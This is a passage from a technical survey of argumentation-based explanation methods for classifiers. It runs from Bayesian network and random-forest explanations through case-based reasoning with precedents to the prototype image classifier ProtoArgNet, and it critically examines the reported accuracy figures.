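They tested the algorithm on forests trained on three datasets: Iris, mushroom descriptions, and PIMA, a set of medical records used to predict diabetes. Between 97.5% and 98% of the sampled combinations had a clear winner. A laptop took about 50 seconds to process 10,000 samples. The table shows some of the reasons they found.

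| Dataset | If | Then | Estimated share | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | petal length is 5.0–5.14 cm | virginica | 1.00 | 407 |
| Mushroom | odour is foul | poisonous | 0.99 | 4,982 |
| Mushroom | edible | odour is not foul | 0.98 | 1,380 |
| PIMA | glucose is above 196.5 | positive | 0.95 | 228 |
| PIMA | no pregnancies, BMI is 26.44–26.5 | negative | 0.92 | 99 |

The estimates for pairs of features used about 100 samples each. For a share of 0.9, the formula then guarantees an error of no more than about 35% at the same confidence. The typical error is much smaller, around 0.03, but the algorithm tries so many pairs that some will reach the threshold of 0.9 by chance. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that even an estimate of 1.00 does not prove that a reason is sufficient. Finding no exceptions in 407 samples is still compatible with exceptions in about 0.7% of cases.

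The choice of inputs to sample matters more. The algorithm gives every combination of ranges equal weight, however few real cases it contains. The mushroom data have a separate yes-or-no feature for each odour and cap shape, and the algorithm samples these independently, so a sampled mushroom can have two cap shapes at once. Potyka and colleagues report one pair of facts about the cap as 0.90-sufficient for "poisonous", but the forest classified about 86% of all samples with a clear winner as poisonous anyway. The 0.90 figure is a fair estimate of the forest's behaviour on these artificial mushrooms, but it is weak evidence of how the forest will behave on the mushrooms it has to classify.

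In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) convert the classifier into a decision diagram and search it for sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of features that are enough to determine the classifier's answer. These sets contain only inputs, whereas argument graphs can also include any variables between the inputs and the answer.

### Supports drawn from dependencies

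Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, wanted to help lawyers and judges follow probabilistic evidence. Their example network has five variables. A motive makes it more likely that the suspect committed the crime and that a psychologist will report a motive. A DNA match can occur because the suspect committed the crime or because he has an identical twin.

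The first phase of the method draws a graph of supports for one variable, here the crime:

1. Add the variables that influence the crime directly, which gives the motive.
2. Add the variables that the crime influences directly, which gives the DNA match.
3. Add the other causes of those effects, which gives the twin.
4. Repeat this for each new variable, without going back over the same connections. This adds the psychologist's report as a support for the motive.

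The third step is necessary because two causes of the same effect become linked once someone observes the effect. In the example, the probability that the suspect is guilty is about 3% before any evidence and about 78% after a DNA match. If he turns out to have an identical twin, the probability drops back to about 3%, because the DNA would then have matched whether or not he was guilty.

The graph nevertheless shows the twin variable as a supporter of the crime variable. Support here means that some value of one variable can be a reason for some value of the other. Having a twin is a reason to think the suspect innocent, so it would be wrong to read the edge as meaning that a twin makes guilt more likely.

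The second phase adds direction and strength by using the observations to build arguments for particular conclusions, such as "the suspect committed the crime". Arguments with incompatible conclusions attack each other, and their strengths, derived from the network's probabilities, help determine which attacks succeed.

Timmer and colleagues prove that the support graph contains exactly the chains through which evidence could affect the chosen variable. Two networks produce the same graph if they differ only in arrow directions that don't affect the dependencies. If the network has no loops, even ignoring the arrows' directions, each variable appears exactly once. Otherwise the graph can grow exponentially. Because the graph omits the probabilities, it can't show how much a chain matters.

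Later work includes more numerical information in the arguments. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives each argument a strength and uses the strengths to approximate the odds that the network calculates. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) orders independent arguments by strength and expresses them in words.

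### Attacks and supports drawn from influence

Rago, Albini and colleagues (2020), in *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, label the edge from variable x to variable y by changing x, with the other influences on y held fixed, and observing how the probability of y's assigned value, y*, changes. The current value of x supports y if every other value of x would make y* less probable, and attacks y if every other value would make y* more probable. If some values would raise the probability and others would lower it, the edge gets no label and is left out of the explanation.

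This strict rule can remove many influences. On a set of German credit records, it labelled only about 52% of them. Rago and colleagues therefore also define a looser rule, which compares the probability of y* with its average over the other values of x, weighted by how common those values are. This rule labelled every influence on the credit records. The two rules agree when every variable has only two values, because there is only one alternative to compare.

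Both kinds of label come from the classifier's own probabilities and need few calculations. On a medical network called Child, an explanation took fewer than 60 predictions, compared with 5,000 for LIME at its default settings. The graph omits these probabilities, so two supports look the same even if one has a much larger effect.

### When a label misdescribes the classifier

An explanation has descriptive accuracy if its contents correspond to how the system works. Albini, Rago and colleagues, in *Descriptive accuracy in explanations*, define three versions for probabilistic classifiers, and develop them further in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (2023):

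- Naive descriptive accuracy requires every feature in the explanation to matter. Changing it alone, in at least one way, must change the probability of the answer.
- Structural descriptive accuracy requires the relations in the explanation to match the connections between variables in the classifier.
- Dialectical descriptive accuracy requires attacks and supports to match negative and positive influences in the classifier.

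Their example is a classifier that predicts a drop in consumer confidence with a probability of 0.60. The inputs include a healthy housing market, negative news and a currency devaluation. Without the negative news, the probability would be 0.35, so the news supports the prediction. With an unhealthy housing market, it would be 1, so the healthy market attacks the prediction. Without the devaluation, it would still be 0.60, so an explanation that mentioned the devaluation would fail even the naive test.

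A label can also mislead when the feature does matter. Suppose the bank's classifier refuses an applicant with medium debts, and the probability of refusal depends on her debts as follows:

| Debts | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.65 |
| High | 0.95 |

If low and high debts are equally common, the average for the alternatives is 0.70. This is above 0.65, so the looser rule labels her medium debts an attack on the refusal, that is, a point in her favour. She would conclude that her debts weren't the problem. But if she reduced them to the low level, the probability of refusal would fall to 0.45 and the bank would grant the loan. The strict rule would give her debts no label, which is less informative but doesn't mislead her.

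Rago and colleagues measured how often labels fail in this way. On the credit records, 18.5% of the labels from the looser rule were wrong for at least one change of value, as were 20.8% of those based on LIME and 19.8% of those based on SHAP. On a dataset of votes, where every variable has two values, all three figures were 0.2% or lower. In one case from the Child network, SHAP showed a patient's age as supporting the diagnosis, although changing the age made the diagnosis more probable. LIME broke the structural requirement in a small weather network by giving wind a negative effect on rain, although wind had no influence on rain in that classifier.

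Albini and colleagues prove that neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees any of the three versions, and they propose a method that satisfies all of them by construction. In a user study, dialectical descriptive accuracy mostly agreed with people's judgements.

The naive test is weaker than the general definition suggests, because it uses only the classifier's inputs and output probabilities. The structural test examines the classifier's internals, but it works only if the classifier's connections are known.

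Influence-driven explanations also apply only to a restricted class of models. These models must compute each variable's value from the variables its arrows point to, treating those variables as independent of one another once that value is known. In Timmer and colleagues' criminal case, the only influence on the crime variable would be the DNA match, so the explanation would leave out the motive and the twin. For larger networks, Rago and colleagues replaced the network with a chain of simple classifiers of this kind and explained the chain. The chain's accuracy averaged 80.6% on data generated from the Child network, so a label that is correct for the chain can be wrong for the network it replaced.

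## Predictions justified by past cases

The arguments in a graph can also be past cases. A bank might defend a refusal by pointing to an earlier applicant with similar debts whom it also refused, as a lawyer cites a precedent. Some researchers use a graph of past cases to make the prediction, while others use past cases to defend whatever a separate black box predicts.

### Past cases that make the prediction

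Čyras, Satoh and Toni (2016), in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, study a method called AA-CBR, short for abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning. Each past case is a set of features with one of two outcomes. The framework has an argument for every past case and two further arguments. The default case has no features and stands for the outcome the system gives when it knows nothing. The new case has features but no outcome yet. The attacks follow these rules:

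- A past case attacks another past case, or the default case, if their outcomes differ and the attacker is more specific, meaning that it has all the target's features and at least one more.
- It does not attack if a third case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two, more specific than the target and less specific than the attacker.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, which removes irrelevant cases from the dispute.

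The system returns the default outcome if the default case is in the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments. Otherwise it returns the other outcome.

Suppose the bank rejects by default and has two past cases. In one, it accepted an applicant with a steady income (feature a). In the other, it rejected an applicant who had a steady income but had missed a payment (features a and b). So ({a, b}, reject) attacks ({a}, accept), which attacks the default ({}, reject). The answer for a new applicant depends on her features:

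- With a alone, the new case lacks b and attacks ({a, b}, reject). Nothing else attacks ({a}, accept), so it stands and defeats the default. The system accepts her.
- With a and b, the new case attacks nothing. The past rejection defeats ({a}, accept) and so defends the default. The system rejects her.
- With b alone, the new case attacks both past cases because they have a. The default stands, and the system rejects her.

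The explanation is a dispute tree about the default case. For the new applicant, whose only feature is a steady income (*a*), the proponent argues for the default rejection, and the opponent cites the accepted applicant with a steady income. The proponent answers with the rejected applicant who had missed a payment, and the opponent replies that the new applicant hasn't missed one. Cocarascu, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Empowered Argumentation for Dialectically Explainable Predictions*, point out that one can also read a counterfactual from a dispute like this. In this example, the bank would have rejected the new applicant if she had missed a payment.

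In their survey, Čyras and colleagues class these explanations as intrinsic, because the dispute consists of the arguments that produced the answer. The applicant with both features can also contest the decision. If she shows that the bank rejected the earlier applicant by mistake, the bank can delete that case, and the same procedure then accepts her.

### When the records disagree

A past case is nearest to the new one if the new case has all its features and no other past case that meets this condition has those features plus others. Čyras, Satoh and Toni prove that when there is only one nearest case, the system returns that case's outcome, whatever the default outcome is.

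When the two nearest past cases have opposite outcomes, the system can, oddly, decide against its own default. Suppose the bank's only records are ({a}, accept) and ({b}, reject), and the new applicant has both features. Neither past case is more specific than the other, so neither attacks the other. If the bank rejects by default, the accepted case defeats the default, and the system accepts her. If the bank accepts by default, the rejected case defeats the default, and the system rejects her. In both versions, the explanation lists the arguments that decided the outcome but omits the past case that agreed with the default, which is a precedent for the opposite answer. *Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) extends the method with supports, so that cases with the same outcome can back one another.

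Real records also contain people with identical features and opposite outcomes. The 2016 version does not allow such cases, whereas Cocarascu and colleagues let them attack each other. Suppose the bank rejects by default and has had 100 applicants whose only feature is a, of whom it accepted one. The accepted case attacks the default and the 99 rejected cases, which attack it back, so the grounded extension contains none of these cases. Nothing in the extension defends the default, so the system accepts the next applicant of this kind, even though the bank rejected 99 of the previous 100.

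*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2021) proposes a variant that handles such conflicts in a more principled way by keeping only "surprising" and "sufficient" cases. The variant is also cautiously monotonic, meaning that adding one of the system's predictions to the past cases doesn't change its other predictions. With the original method, if the bank added an applicant it had just accepted to its past cases, its decision on another applicant could change.

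### Accuracy on mushrooms, faces and reviews

Cocarascu and colleagues generalised AA-CBR so that the user can choose the default case, the meaning of "more specific" and the test for irrelevance. They compared its accuracy with that of decision trees and other classifiers. The scores below are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of positives that the classifier finds).

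| Data | Argumentation | Decision tree | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, 6,000 training examples | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.61 (neural network) |
| Mushrooms, 5,000 training examples | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 (neural network) |
| Celebrity photographs, male or female | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 (nearest neighbours) |
| Photographs of objects, person or not | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 (nearest neighbours) |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 0.74 | 0.73 | none |
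| Amazon product reviews, positive or negative | 0.80 | 0.77 | none |

The mushroom results look the best but are the hardest to trust. Both baselines did worse with 6,000 training examples than with 5,000, which suggests a problem with how they were trained. Prakken and Ratsma got a perfect F1 score on the mushroom data with an off-the-shelf decision tree. The trees in the table used only 22 of the 126 features, but argumentation scored 0.98 with the same 22, so the missing features can't fully explain the trees' lower scores.

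Argumentation needs the smaller set of features. Every mushroom has one value for each of 22 attributes, so no mushroom's full description contains another's. With all 126 features, no past case would be more specific than another, and the new case would attack every past case that wasn't identical to it. The system would be a lookup table that labelled every mushroom without an identical past case "edible", the default. Cocarascu and colleagues chose that default because it gave the best scores, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might prefer "poisonous" as the default.

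For the celebrity photographs, the system used attributes that people had labelled by hand, and the best default case had the single feature "Wearing Lipstick" and the outcome "female". Under the rules, a new case without that label attacks and defeats the default case, so the system must classify everyone without lipstick as male. The reported recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.79 fit this if "male" is the positive class, because the system finds the men but also labels many women as men. Arguments among past cases therefore contribute little to the score of 0.88. The explanation would at least reveal this, because it would show that the only point of dispute is that the default case includes lipstick and the new case does not.

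The review data consisted of 1,000 sentences from each website, and the features were selected words. The best results came from a new definition of "more specific", under which one sentence is more specific than another if it has more of the selected words and their total weight is higher. A long positive sentence can therefore attack a short negative one even if they share no words, so an attack no longer marks an exception to an earlier case, as it did in the loan example. The method beat decision trees by one to three points, but Cocarascu and colleagues picked the best of several configurations using the same cross-validation results they report, which tends to overstate performance.

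They did not test the explanations on people, and they warn that disputes with tens of arguments may be too complicated to follow. The explanations also don't cover the choice of features, which an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses its input) made for the mushrooms and a random forest made for the reviews. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) applies the method to images by adding slot attention, a neural technique for dividing an image into objects. Again, the dispute can explain what follows from the objects but not how the network found them.

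### Defending a black box with precedents

AA-CBR does not consider whether a feature counts for or against an outcome, although a bank knows that missed payments and high debts count against an applicant. Suppose the bank once accepted someone with a steady income, a missed payment and high debts. A new applicant has the same income and missed payment but low debts. The earlier case is a strong argument for accepting her, since the bank accepted someone in a worse position. AA-CBR discards it because the earlier applicant had high debts, a feature the new one lacks.

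Prakken and Ratsma (2022) make this criticism in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, which instead uses past cases to justify a black box's classification of a new case. Their method searches the black box's training data for precedents that support the output. It doesn't need access to the model, but it does need information about which outcome each feature favours.

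The method is based on Horty's theory of precedent. A precedent forces its outcome in a new case if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome in every respect. A difference weakens the precedent only if the precedent had a point in favour of the outcome that the new case lacks, or the new case has a point against it that the precedent didn't have. The best precedents are those for which no other precedent's weakening differences are a proper subset of their own.

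Prakken and Ratsma's main example is a lawsuit over trade secrets. The defendant bribed an employee to get the secret. The plaintiff had taken security measures but had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the product could be reverse-engineered. The black box predicts that the plaintiff wins. The justification is a game between a proponent and an opponent of that outcome:

1. The proponent cites a case that the plaintiff won. There the defendant had obtained the secret by deception, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. The plaintiff had also disclosed the secret, and the information was available elsewhere.
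2. The opponent distinguishes the precedent: nobody deceived the plaintiff this time, and the product can be reverse-engineered.
3. The proponent downplays these differences. Bribery is a dishonest means, as deception was. Reverse engineering is another way of getting the information without the plaintiff, so it takes the place of "available elsewhere".
4. The opponent cites a counterexample, a case with bribery that the defendant won.
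5. The proponent replies that the first precedent, once adjusted for the replacements in step 3, matches the new case exactly, so the counterexample has lost its force.

The proponent has to answer every attack, and these answers together form the justification. Each answer is an assumption that the reader can accept or reject. For example, a reader who thinks bribery is less serious than deception can dispute the prediction on that point.

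The basic model includes no reasons for such replacements, which is why Prakken and Ratsma call it "top-level". It also lets the proponent say that a difference doesn't matter without naming anything that makes up for it. This move means the proponent can always win if there is any precedent to cite, even when the precedents force the opposite outcome. The method can therefore justify a wrong prediction as well as a right one, though the two justifications differ in how much the reader has to accept.

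### How consistent real data are

A set of precedents is inconsistent if one case received an outcome and another case, at least as strong for that outcome, received the opposite one. For example, a bank's decisions are inconsistent if it accepted one applicant but rejected another with a higher income and lower debts. Prakken and Ratsma measured consistency in the mushroom data, in records of telephone customer churn (whether customers cancelled their contracts), and in applications to a master's programme.

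| | Mushrooms | Customer churn | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Consistent cases | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Cases to remove to make the rest consistent | 0.3% | 11.4% | 3.2% |
| Cases with a precedent that has no relevant differences | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |

More than half the churn cases conflict with another case, which is not surprising, since two customers with the same contract may have different reasons for staying or leaving. A warning about such conflicts would be useful in itself, because the best classifier for the churn data had an F1 score of 0.89 on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones.

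The fourth row is more of a problem. When a precedent has no relevant differences, the opponent can't distinguish it, and the justification amounts to "here is a similar case". Only about 14 of the 8,124 mushrooms require any distinguishing or downplaying. Such trivial justifications become more common as the amount of data grows, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a precedent with no relevant differences. In random samples of 500 cases, 77% of the justifications were trivial for mushrooms and 62% for churn. There are also dozens of equally good precedents, so the one the user sees is somewhat arbitrary.

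Prakken and Ratsma also tested the method on the predictions of actual classifiers. For admissions, 95% of correct predictions had a precedent with no relevant differences, compared with 69% of incorrect ones. A user who saw that a precedent had to be defended against such differences would have some reason to doubt the prediction. For churn, the figures were 97% and 94%, so the justifications gave hardly any sign of which predictions were wrong.

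Some of the inconsistency may come from how Prakken and Ratsma decided which outcome each feature favours. They used the feature's correlation with the outcome across the whole dataset. In their example, a purple colour suggests that a mushroom is edible only if the mushroom is large. Their model gives every feature one fixed direction, so it can't represent this, or a measurement like blood pressure, where both high and low values are bad. Neural networks often learn such patterns, and Prakken and Ratsma say that their approach may be less suitable for non-linear models.

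Peters, Bex and Prakken handle inconsistency without deleting cases in *Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases Using Authoritativeness* (2022) and *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (2023). They score each precedent from 0 to 1 by how well the other cases support it, and prefer to cite precedents with high scores. For example, two identical customers are good precedents if both stayed, but weak ones if one stayed and the other left. Citing a precedent then implies that cases like it usually have the same outcome, rather than always.

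The 2023 paper also uses the black box's earlier predictions as precedents when the training data are unavailable. These precedents show only that the model is consistent with itself, whereas precedents from training data show that the output agrees with how people labelled a similar case. For example, if a network had always refused applicants from one postcode, those refusals would serve as precedents for refusing the next applicant from there.

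### Justifying an output without explaining it

The obvious objection is that the method does not use the model's internal workings. It uses only the new case, the model's output for that case and a collection of precedents. If the bank replaced its neural network with a coin toss that also produced "refuse", the applicant would get the same justification, as long as the precedents came from the same training data. Even Vilone and Longo's extracted rules depend on the network's predictions for a whole dataset, whereas this method uses a single prediction.

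Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that "the explanation can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". Peters and colleagues reserve the word "justification" for methods of this kind and state that justifications do not explain a model's actual behaviour. Justifications are meant to show the user whether precedent forces the outcome and, if it doesn't, which assumptions would make the outcome acceptable. A user who finds those assumptions unreasonable has grounds to criticise the decision.

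Rudin, a computer scientist, has a related objection to explaining black boxes with a second, simpler model. If the second model is worse, it may lead users to reject correct predictions, and if it is as good, the black box is unnecessary. She recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method can't compete with the black box because it makes no predictions of its own. It only sets out what one has to believe to accept the black box's answer. They think researchers should develop and test both interpretable models and methods like theirs.

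Their defence is reasonable for someone who has to review a decision. An appeal court also examines the reasons given for a judgment rather than the judge's private thinking. But the defence works only if bad decisions tend to get visibly bad justifications, and on the full churn data they rarely did.

The justification also gives an applicant less power to change the answer than a dispute in AA-CBR does. If she shows that the bank's cited precedent was a mistake, she may persuade a human reviewer, but the black box's answer stays the same, and the method can cite another of the dozens of best precedents.

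### From justification back to prediction

*Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) later tied the justifications somewhat more closely to the model by using preferences between features to restrict which can make up for which. Experts can supply these preferences, or a program can derive them from the black box's SHAP scores. The proponent can then say that a low debt makes up for a missed payment only if debt counts sufficiently more than missed payments. The justifications still don't explain how the model reached its output, but two models that weigh the features differently could now get different justifications.

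In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), the same researchers drop the black box's prediction and use the game itself to predict the outcome. They play it once for each outcome and no longer allow the proponent to dismiss a difference without naming something that outweighs it. If the proponent can win for only one outcome, the classifier predicts that outcome. If she can win for both or neither, it predicts the more common outcome in the data. Peters and colleagues see some merit in these failures because they show the user that precedent doesn't settle the case.

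Peters and colleagues compared this classifier with decision trees and random forests on admissions, churn, COMPAS and a database of terrorist incidents, where the task was to identify suicide attacks. They conclude that it is comparable to decision trees for some tasks, although it may depend on the fallback. How often it does so matters because 94.8% of incidents in the terrorism data belong to the more common class, so a classifier that used only the fallback would be right 94.8% of the time without citing any precedent. They therefore also report scores that are less sensitive to unbalanced classes.

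With this change, the precedents in the dispute again help produce the answer, as they do in AA-CBR. But the preferences still come from SHAP scores, now computed for a separate gradient-boosting model, a large ensemble of decision trees. By default, one group of features can outweigh another only if its total score is more than three times as high. A police officer could follow every step of a dispute about an incident and still not know why the weapon counted for more than the number of casualties, because that preference comes from a model the dispute doesn't show.

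## An image classifier with argumentation built in

Some image classifiers also answer by comparison with training examples, but they compare parts of images instead of whole cases. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Such a network might label a photograph "Baird's sparrow" because the beak and the tail resemble those in its training photographs of that species. *ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) presents a classifier of this kind whose last layers have the form of a QBAF.

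### Classifying by typical parts

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a ProtoPNet as three components in sequence:

1. The backbone, a convolutional network, turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The prototype layer compares every vector in the grid with a set of learned prototypes and keeps the best match for each prototype.
3. The final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give each class a score.

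A prototype is a vector learned during training, so it has no picture of its own. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains that ProtoPNet illustrates each prototype with the training image patch whose vector is closest to it. The user sees that patch next to the matching region of the new image. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of a similar network without prototypes.

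### From patches to super-prototypes

ProtoArgNet replaces the final layer with a small network. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels goes through these steps:

1. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors.
2. The prototype layer compares the vector z at each of the 49 positions with 1,024 prototypes, which all the classes share. The similarity to prototype p is the cosine p · z / (‖p‖ ‖z‖), which runs from −1 to 1. Each prototype thus gets a map of 49 similarities.
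3. The next layer keeps the highest value in each map and sets the others to zero. If several prototypes peak at the same position, only the strongest stays active.
4. A hidden layer combines the prototypes' maps into 400 new maps. At each position, hidden map i has the value σ(Σ w(j, i) · M(j) + b(i)), where M(j) is the value of prototype j's map at that position, b(i) is a bias and σ is the activation function.
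5. Weighted sums of the hidden maps give one map per class, called its super-prototype. Adding up the 49 values in a super-prototype gives the score for the class.

Step 4 works like a layer of an MLP, with maps in place of single numbers. Ayoobi and colleagues can therefore merge similar hidden maps and translate the result into a QBAF, as they did with neurons in SpArX. The QBAF's arguments are the prototypes' maps, the groups of hidden maps and the super-prototypes.

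In their main example, Ayoobi and colleagues painted the tail black in a photograph of a Baird's sparrow. The prototypes for the beak and eye support one hidden argument, those for the neck and upper wing support a second, and the one for the tail supports a third. The first two arguments support the super-prototype for Baird's sparrow, and the third attacks it. The user sees the photograph with the head in green and the tail in red, meaning "the head looks like a Baird's sparrow, but the tail differs". ProtoPNet's explanations, by contrast, normally list only resemblances. The example is also a small test, because Ayoobi and colleagues knew the tail was wrong and the explanation correctly marked it as different.

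The translation fits ProtoArgNet less well than it fits networks with a logistic activation function, because ProtoArgNet uses GELU. GELU decreases slightly as its input rises to about −0.75, then increases. In the decreasing range, a stronger supporter lowers its target's strength. The effect is small, but it violates monotonicity, the principle that justified calling the edges supports and attacks.

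### One part or the other, but not both

Suppose a species has either a striped wing or a black tail, but never both. A classifier that adds up part scores can't learn this rule. Let c be the score with neither part, u what the wing adds, v what the tail adds, and t the threshold for accepting the species. Each part alone must be enough, so c + u and c + v are both above t, and their sum, 2c + u + v, is above 2t. The classifier must also reject birds with neither part or both, so c and c + u + v are each at most t. Their sum is also 2c + u + v, so it would have to be at most 2t, which is a contradiction.

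A hidden layer with two neurons solves the problem. The first neuron outputs s, the number of parts present, and the second outputs s − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The class score is the first output minus twice the second, so it is 1 when exactly one part is present and 0 otherwise. In the corresponding QBAF, the first neuron supports the species and the second, which is active only when both parts are present, attacks it.

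*Argumentative Interpretable Image Classification* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2024) describes a predecessor, ProtoSpArX, that can use this solution. It multiplies the prototypes' maps by learned weights for each position and sums the results over all positions to get one score per class, before passing the scores through an MLP. The MLP's input can therefore combine evidence from the wing and the tail.

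Ayoobi and colleagues also claim that ProtoArgNet can learn "exclusive or" relations because MLPs can. But they moved the hidden layer before the sum over positions, and their published equations don't support the claim for parts in different places. The hidden layer processes each position separately, and at most one prototype is active at each position, so the layer never receives the wing and the tail together. It can make a part count for more in one place than in another. After that, the network only adds, so once step 3 has selected the active prototypes, the score has the form c + u + v again.

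Yet ProtoArgNet did very well on a task that seems to need such relations. Ayoobi and colleagues generated 10,000 images, adapted from a dataset called SHAPES, each showing a 3 by 3 grid of coloured circles, triangles and squares. An image is in class 1 if some row has a triangle at one end and a circle at the other. ProtoArgNet classified 99.8% of the images correctly, while eight other prototype-based methods scored about 50%, which is chance.

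Unless the released code differs from the equations, the earlier layers must have done much of this work. The convolutional layers could have learned a single feature for "triangle here with a circle across from it", which the QBAF would show as one prototype. One could test this by erasing the circle and checking whether the similarity at the triangle's position changes.

The other eight methods' results are also odd. An image without any triangles or without any circles must be in class 0. If every cell gets a random shape, a method that only detects which parts are present should be able to reach about 55% from this alone. None of them did, which suggests that something went wrong in their training.

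### Accuracy and size

The other tests used photographs of 200 bird species (CUB) and 196 car models (Cars), and brain scans showing one of three kinds of tumour or none. The table compares ProtoArgNet with ProtoPool, ST-ProtoPNet and the original ProtoPNet. Of the other methods tested, ProtoPool was the strongest on cars, and ST-ProtoPNet was the strongest on birds and brain scans.

| Method | Birds | Cars | Brain scans | SHAPES | Active prototypes per bird image |
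|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 50.6% | 1,148 |
| ProtoPool | 80.3% | 88.9% | 98.3% | 49.7% | 95 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 83.6% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 50.2% | 1,167 |
| ProtoArgNet | 85.4% | 89.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 25 |

ProtoArgNet was the most accurate on all four datasets, although its lead on cars was only 0.4 points. Ayoobi and colleagues did not compare it with an ordinary ResNet-50, so their results don't show whether using prototypes reduces accuracy.

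They also tested the network with a simple weighted sum in place of the hidden layer. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 83.5% on birds and from 89.3% to 88.9% on cars. In their results, this simpler version is 0.1 points behind ST-ProtoPNet on birds and level with ProtoPool on cars, although they write that it still beats the state of the art. The hidden layer, which makes the argumentation interesting, thus contributes modestly to accuracy on real photographs.

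The last column of the table is Ayoobi and colleagues' measure of how much a reader has to take in. ProtoArgNet can have at most 49 active prototypes on these photographs, because step 3 allows one per position, and on cars it averaged about 8. But the column overstates ProtoArgNet's advantage over ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are divided among 200 species, so someone who only wants to know why it chose one species may need to look at just ten. The count also leaves out ProtoArgNet's hidden arguments and edges, which ProtoPNet doesn't have.

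Without compression, the whole graph has nearly half a million edges. Compression reduces it at little cost in accuracy:

| Hidden maps | Birds | Cars | Brain scans | SHAPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, uncompressed | 85.4% | 89.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 80, after merging | 85.4% | 89.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 24, after merging | 85.1% | 88.8% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 50, trained at that size | 83.5% | 87.7% | 97.6% | not reported |

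The last row comes from the technical report on the same system, *ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023). It is good evidence for merging, because a network cut down to 24 hidden maps was more accurate than one that started with only 50. But the graph for a single class still has about 600 edges, with 25 active prototypes and 24 hidden arguments. The picture of the sparrow with its green head and red tail is much easier to read, but it leaves out the hidden arguments.

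Two networks can also be equally accurate, each right about 85% of birds, but wrong about different ones. Ayoobi and colleagues don't report how often the compressed network agrees with the full one. They also merge maps based on how similar they are on inputs close to the image being explained, so two photographs can get different hidden arguments. The explanation is intrinsic only if the compressed network makes the prediction. If the full network makes it, the compressed graph is an approximation, as in SpArX.

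### The part that stays opaque

The QBAF takes a prototype match as given. ResNet-50 computes the vectors behind that match, and its millions of weights are no easier to interpret here than in any other classifier. The graph shows how the tail counted against Baird's sparrow, but not why the network treated the tail as unusual.

The picture attached to a prototype is only a rough guide to what it detects. Each position in the grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that the region influencing a match is much larger than the patch the user sees. A "tail" prototype might respond partly to the branch the bird is sitting on. The technical report on ProtoArgNet also cites evidence that the network can treat two patches as similar when they look nothing alike to people, and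 that small changes to an image can exploit this to produce absurd explanations.

Ayoobi and colleagues concede that some prototypes may mean nothing to humans, but say the same is true of features in black-box models. They argue that prototypes at least let people detect whether a decision rests on meaningful patterns or on statistical accidents. People can do this when the accident is visible, for example when the matching patch shows only sky, but not when the patch shows a tail and the network is using the branch.

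The difference matters most in the medical example. A radiologist sees that the network scores meningioma highest, with one region of the scan in red. The super-prototype for glioma, a malignant tumour, shows the same region in green, so she might examine it more closely. This would be useful, but no radiologists tried it, and she can't tell from the colours whether the network reacted to tissue or to a scanner artefact.

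### Two agents argue about a trained classifier

In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) leave the classifier unchanged and train two agents to debate its prediction. The proponent argues for the class the classifier predicts, and the opponent argues for the class ranked second. The explanation is post-hoc, whereas ProtoArgNet's argument layers are part of the classifier.

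The arguments are the classifier's internal features. Its convolutional layers turn an image into a set of vectors. Kori and colleagues learn a codebook of typical vectors for each class, replace each of the image's vectors with the nearest entry in the predicted class's codebook, and train a surrogate to reproduce the classifier's output from these entries. Each agent draws its arguments from the codebook of its own class, and the user sees them as highlighted regions of the image.

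The agents take turns presenting one feature at a time. When an agent receives a new feature, it recomputes its confidence in the predicted class. If the confidence falls, the feature is an attack for that agent. Otherwise, it is a support. The exchange is "free" because the same feature can be an attack for one agent and a support for the other. In Kori and colleagues' illustration, one agent gives pineapple as a reason to avoid a pizzeria, and the other takes it as a reason to go.

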